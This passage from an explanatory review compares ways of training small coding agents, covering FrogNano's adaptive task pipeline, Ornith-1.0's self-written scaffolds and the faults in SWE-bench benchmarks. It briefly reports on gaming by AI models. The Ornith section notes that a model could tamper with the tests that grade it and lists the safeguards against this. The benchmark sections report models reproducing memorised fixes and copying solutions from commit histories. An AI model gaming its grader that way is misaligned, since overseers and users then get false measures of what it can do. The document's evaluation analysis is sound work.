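Reinforcement learning is still expensive and unstable. A run took one to two days on eight machines with H100 GPUs. Renting the sandboxes from a commercial provider would have cost about $3,150, about as much as generating 16,000 trajectories with Ai2's method and training on them. Many runs collapsed after 300 steps, though more reliable sandboxes sometimes allowed a run to continue smoothly for 1,000. Ivison and colleagues warn that the cost of running so many containers may still be too high for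 academic groups.

Raoof and colleagues show why Ai2's choice made sense for Qwen 3. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, the share of their 100 SWE-bench issues it resolved fell from 5% to 1%. After a round of imitation it resolved 24%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 36%. On the full benchmark, however, their 8B model trained by imitation alone on 100,000 trajectories resolved 38.9% of issues, against 31.9% for the model trained with both methods.

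### FrogNano: tasks that follow the learner

FrogNano, a 4-billion-parameter model from Microsoft Research, is the clearest case for reinforcement learning. In September, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) reported in *FrogNano* that it scored 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Several of them had worked on *BugPilot*, in which student models were trained on Claude's trajectories. They used no teacher trajectories for FrogNano, although stronger models wrote the tasks.

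Kim and colleagues first had to change the scaffold. The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, resolved only 8.3% of issues in an elaborate scaffold similar to SWE-agent, and it ran out of turns in about 96% of its attempts. They wrote a simpler scaffold called Leaf, with five tools modelled on Claude Code's and no submit command, in which the same model resolved 37.2%. The much larger MiniMax-M2.5 scored 66.5% in both scaffolds.

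The training tasks come from a pipeline called TaskPilot:

1. A language model receives a real repository and writes an issue, a fix and hidden tests.
2. The pipeline checks that the tests fail on the original code and pass with the fix.
3. The current version of the student attempts the task several times.
4. If it succeeds too often or too rarely, the language model revises the task and the student tries again. The target is success in about half the attempts.
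5. After about 300 tasks, the student trains on them, and the improved student becomes the judge of difficulty for the next round.

In one task, the student had to fix how a library for grouping data chose an interval. It always failed when the issue didn't say whether the interval included its endpoints, and always succeeded when the issue named the faulty class and the error message. When the issue described the required behaviour exactly but didn't locate the fault, the student succeeded 50% of the time, which was the target rate.

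A target of 50% makes it unlikely that a task's rollouts all succeed or all fail, in which case the model would learn nothing from them. For eight rollouts with a success rate of p, the chance of such a uniform result is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

It is 0.8% at p = 0.5 and 66% at p = 0.05. A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the student improves, because p approaches 1 for more of them.

Five rounds raised the score from 39.4% to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and 61.5%. For the last round, Kim and colleagues switched to a stronger task writer and harder tasks because an earlier attempt at that round had raised the score less. They also trained on about 300 real tasks filtered for the right difficulty, which gave 48.0%, about the same as one round of synthetic tasks.

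FrogNano is an eighth the size of SERA-32B, and its final score is 7.3 points higher than SERA-32B's best. But its training added 22 points, slightly less than the 25 that SERA's training added with a 32K-token context. FrogNano started 15 points higher and had a 131K-token context. In mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold it had not trained with, training raised its score by only 12.6 points, from 43.8% to 56.4%. Kim and colleagues also used SWE-bench Verified to choose between versions during training, so its final score is probably a little too high. On SWE-bench Pro, which they kept for the final test, FrogNano resolved 37.6%.

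The training used 256,000 rollouts (five rounds of 200 updates, with 256 rollouts per update), about ten times the number of trajectories used to train SERA-32B. A group with one machine of eight B200 GPUs could run them because the model is so small.

### Ornith-1.0: a high score from a strong base

In June 2026, DeepReinforce released Ornith-1.0, a family of coding models with 9 to 397 billion parameters. The model card, ornith-ai's *Ornith-1.0-35B*, reports that the 35B model resolves 75.6% of SWE-bench Verified. DeepReinforce used reinforcement learning to train the models to write parts of their own scaffold as well as the solution. Training rewards the scaffold and the solution together, so a model can discover better ways to organize its search.

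A model that writes its own scaffold has more ways to cheat, such as changing the tests that grade it. Open Source For You's *DeepReinforce Open Sources Ornith-1.0 Coding Models* describes three safeguards: an isolated environment that the model cannot change, a program that detects tampering, and a language model that can overrule a passing grade.

Most of the 35B model's score comes from its base, Qwen3.5-35B, which already resolves 70.0%. DeepReinforce's training added 5.6 points, while Alibaba's own next version, Qwen3.6-35B, gained 3.4 points over the same base. The smaller Ornith-1.0-9B gained 16.2 points over Qwen3.5-9B, from 53.2% to 69.4%, according to a copy of its model card on AlphaNeural.

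DeepReinforce tested the Ornith models in a standard scaffold, OpenHands, so the scores do not show how useful the self-written scaffolds are. The model card also includes no experiment that separates the effect of these scaffolds from that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Willison (2026), in *Ornith-1.0*, calls Ornith an open-weight model. Other researchers can use it, but the card lists no training data, so they cannot repeat its training as they can with SERA, OpenThinkerAgent and Tmax.

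| Agent | Base model | Method | Scaffold | Context | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | Qwen3-32B | Imitation | SWE-agent | 32K | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | Qwen3-32B | Imitation | Better of two | – | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Reinforcement learning | Own | 64K | 46.2% | 55.3% |
| FrogNano | Qwen3.5-4B | Reinforcement learning | Leaf | 131K | 39.4% | 61.5% |
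| Ornith-1.0-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Reinforcement learning | OpenHands | 256K | 53.2% | 69.4% |
| Ornith-1.0-35B | Qwen3.5-35B | Reinforcement learning | OpenHands | 256K | 70.0% | 75.6% |

The scores in the "before" column depend heavily on test conditions. Qwen3.5-9B is listed at both 46.2% and 53.2%, and Zeng and colleagues measured 59.6% for the same model. That 13-point spread is larger than the gain from training Tmax-9B, so only the difference within a row is much use for judging a training method. None of these teams trained the same Qwen 3.5 model by both methods on equally good data, which would be the fairest test of Ai2's choice.

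### SWE-bench Verified loses its standing

Less than a month after SERA's release, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

One problem is faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is about 16% of the benchmark. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

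The other is contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some issues or their fixes from memory. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the fix for a Django bug, including the line numbers.

For SERA, the contamination matters more than the faulty tests. SERA-32B and OpenThinkerAgent-32B are both based on Qwen3-32B, so whatever it had memorized helped both. A comparison with agents based on Qwen 3.5 could partly reflect differences in what the base models had memorized. OpenAI did not test the Qwen models, so nobody knows how much of their 23-point improvement comes from having seen more of the benchmark.

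OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in Pro are broken. The best models still pass 80.3% of all tasks, so they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some could do so by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that models did this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

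No single benchmark has become the standard. Makers of small open models still report SWE-bench Verified, while frontier companies use a mix of newer tests. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

### The distance to the frontier

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists scores from September for several leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cognition developed both the SWE-2 model and the FrontierCode benchmark. The DeepSWE benchmark is unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name.

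| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 50.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 67.4% | 74.1% | 73.0% | 68.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 91.4% | 89.9% | 92.8% | 88.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.8% | 57.9% | 27.3% | 21.5% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Ornith-1.0-35B scored 64.2% and Tmax-9B scored 29.6%. SERA-32B scored 9.7% on the slightly different version 2.0. Small open agents have improved quickly but remain far behind on terminal tasks.

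SWE-2 also shows that reinforcement learning can still improve the strongest models. Cognition started from Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and gained another five to six points on many benchmarks. This fits the view of Shen and colleagues that a lab can't rely on imitation once it has no better model to copy.

Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how agents perform on private code, which was Ai2's main argument for specialization. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a September benchmark built on codebases the company licensed from businesses. In one task, the agent must repair an invoicing service that has stopped charging tax. Each client business has its own tax rules, some customers are exempt, and the agent has to work with an outside tax service.

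| System | Real-SWE |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI | 16.2% |

The ranking is uncertain because the benchmark has only ten tasks, each of which every system attempted eight times. Fable succeeded in four more of its 80 attempts than GPT-6 Astra. The overall level of the scores is more informative than the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol resolves 72.7% of DeepSWE but only 16.2% on this benchmark.

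Specialized agents of the kind Ai2 proposed might improve on the low scores on private code, but Specific Labs tested only general models, so its results do not show that fine-tuning would help. The tasks are also difficult for reasons unrelated to privacy, since many involve several services and brief instructions. Ai2's pipeline could not generate trajectories for the invoicing service, which is written in TypeScript.
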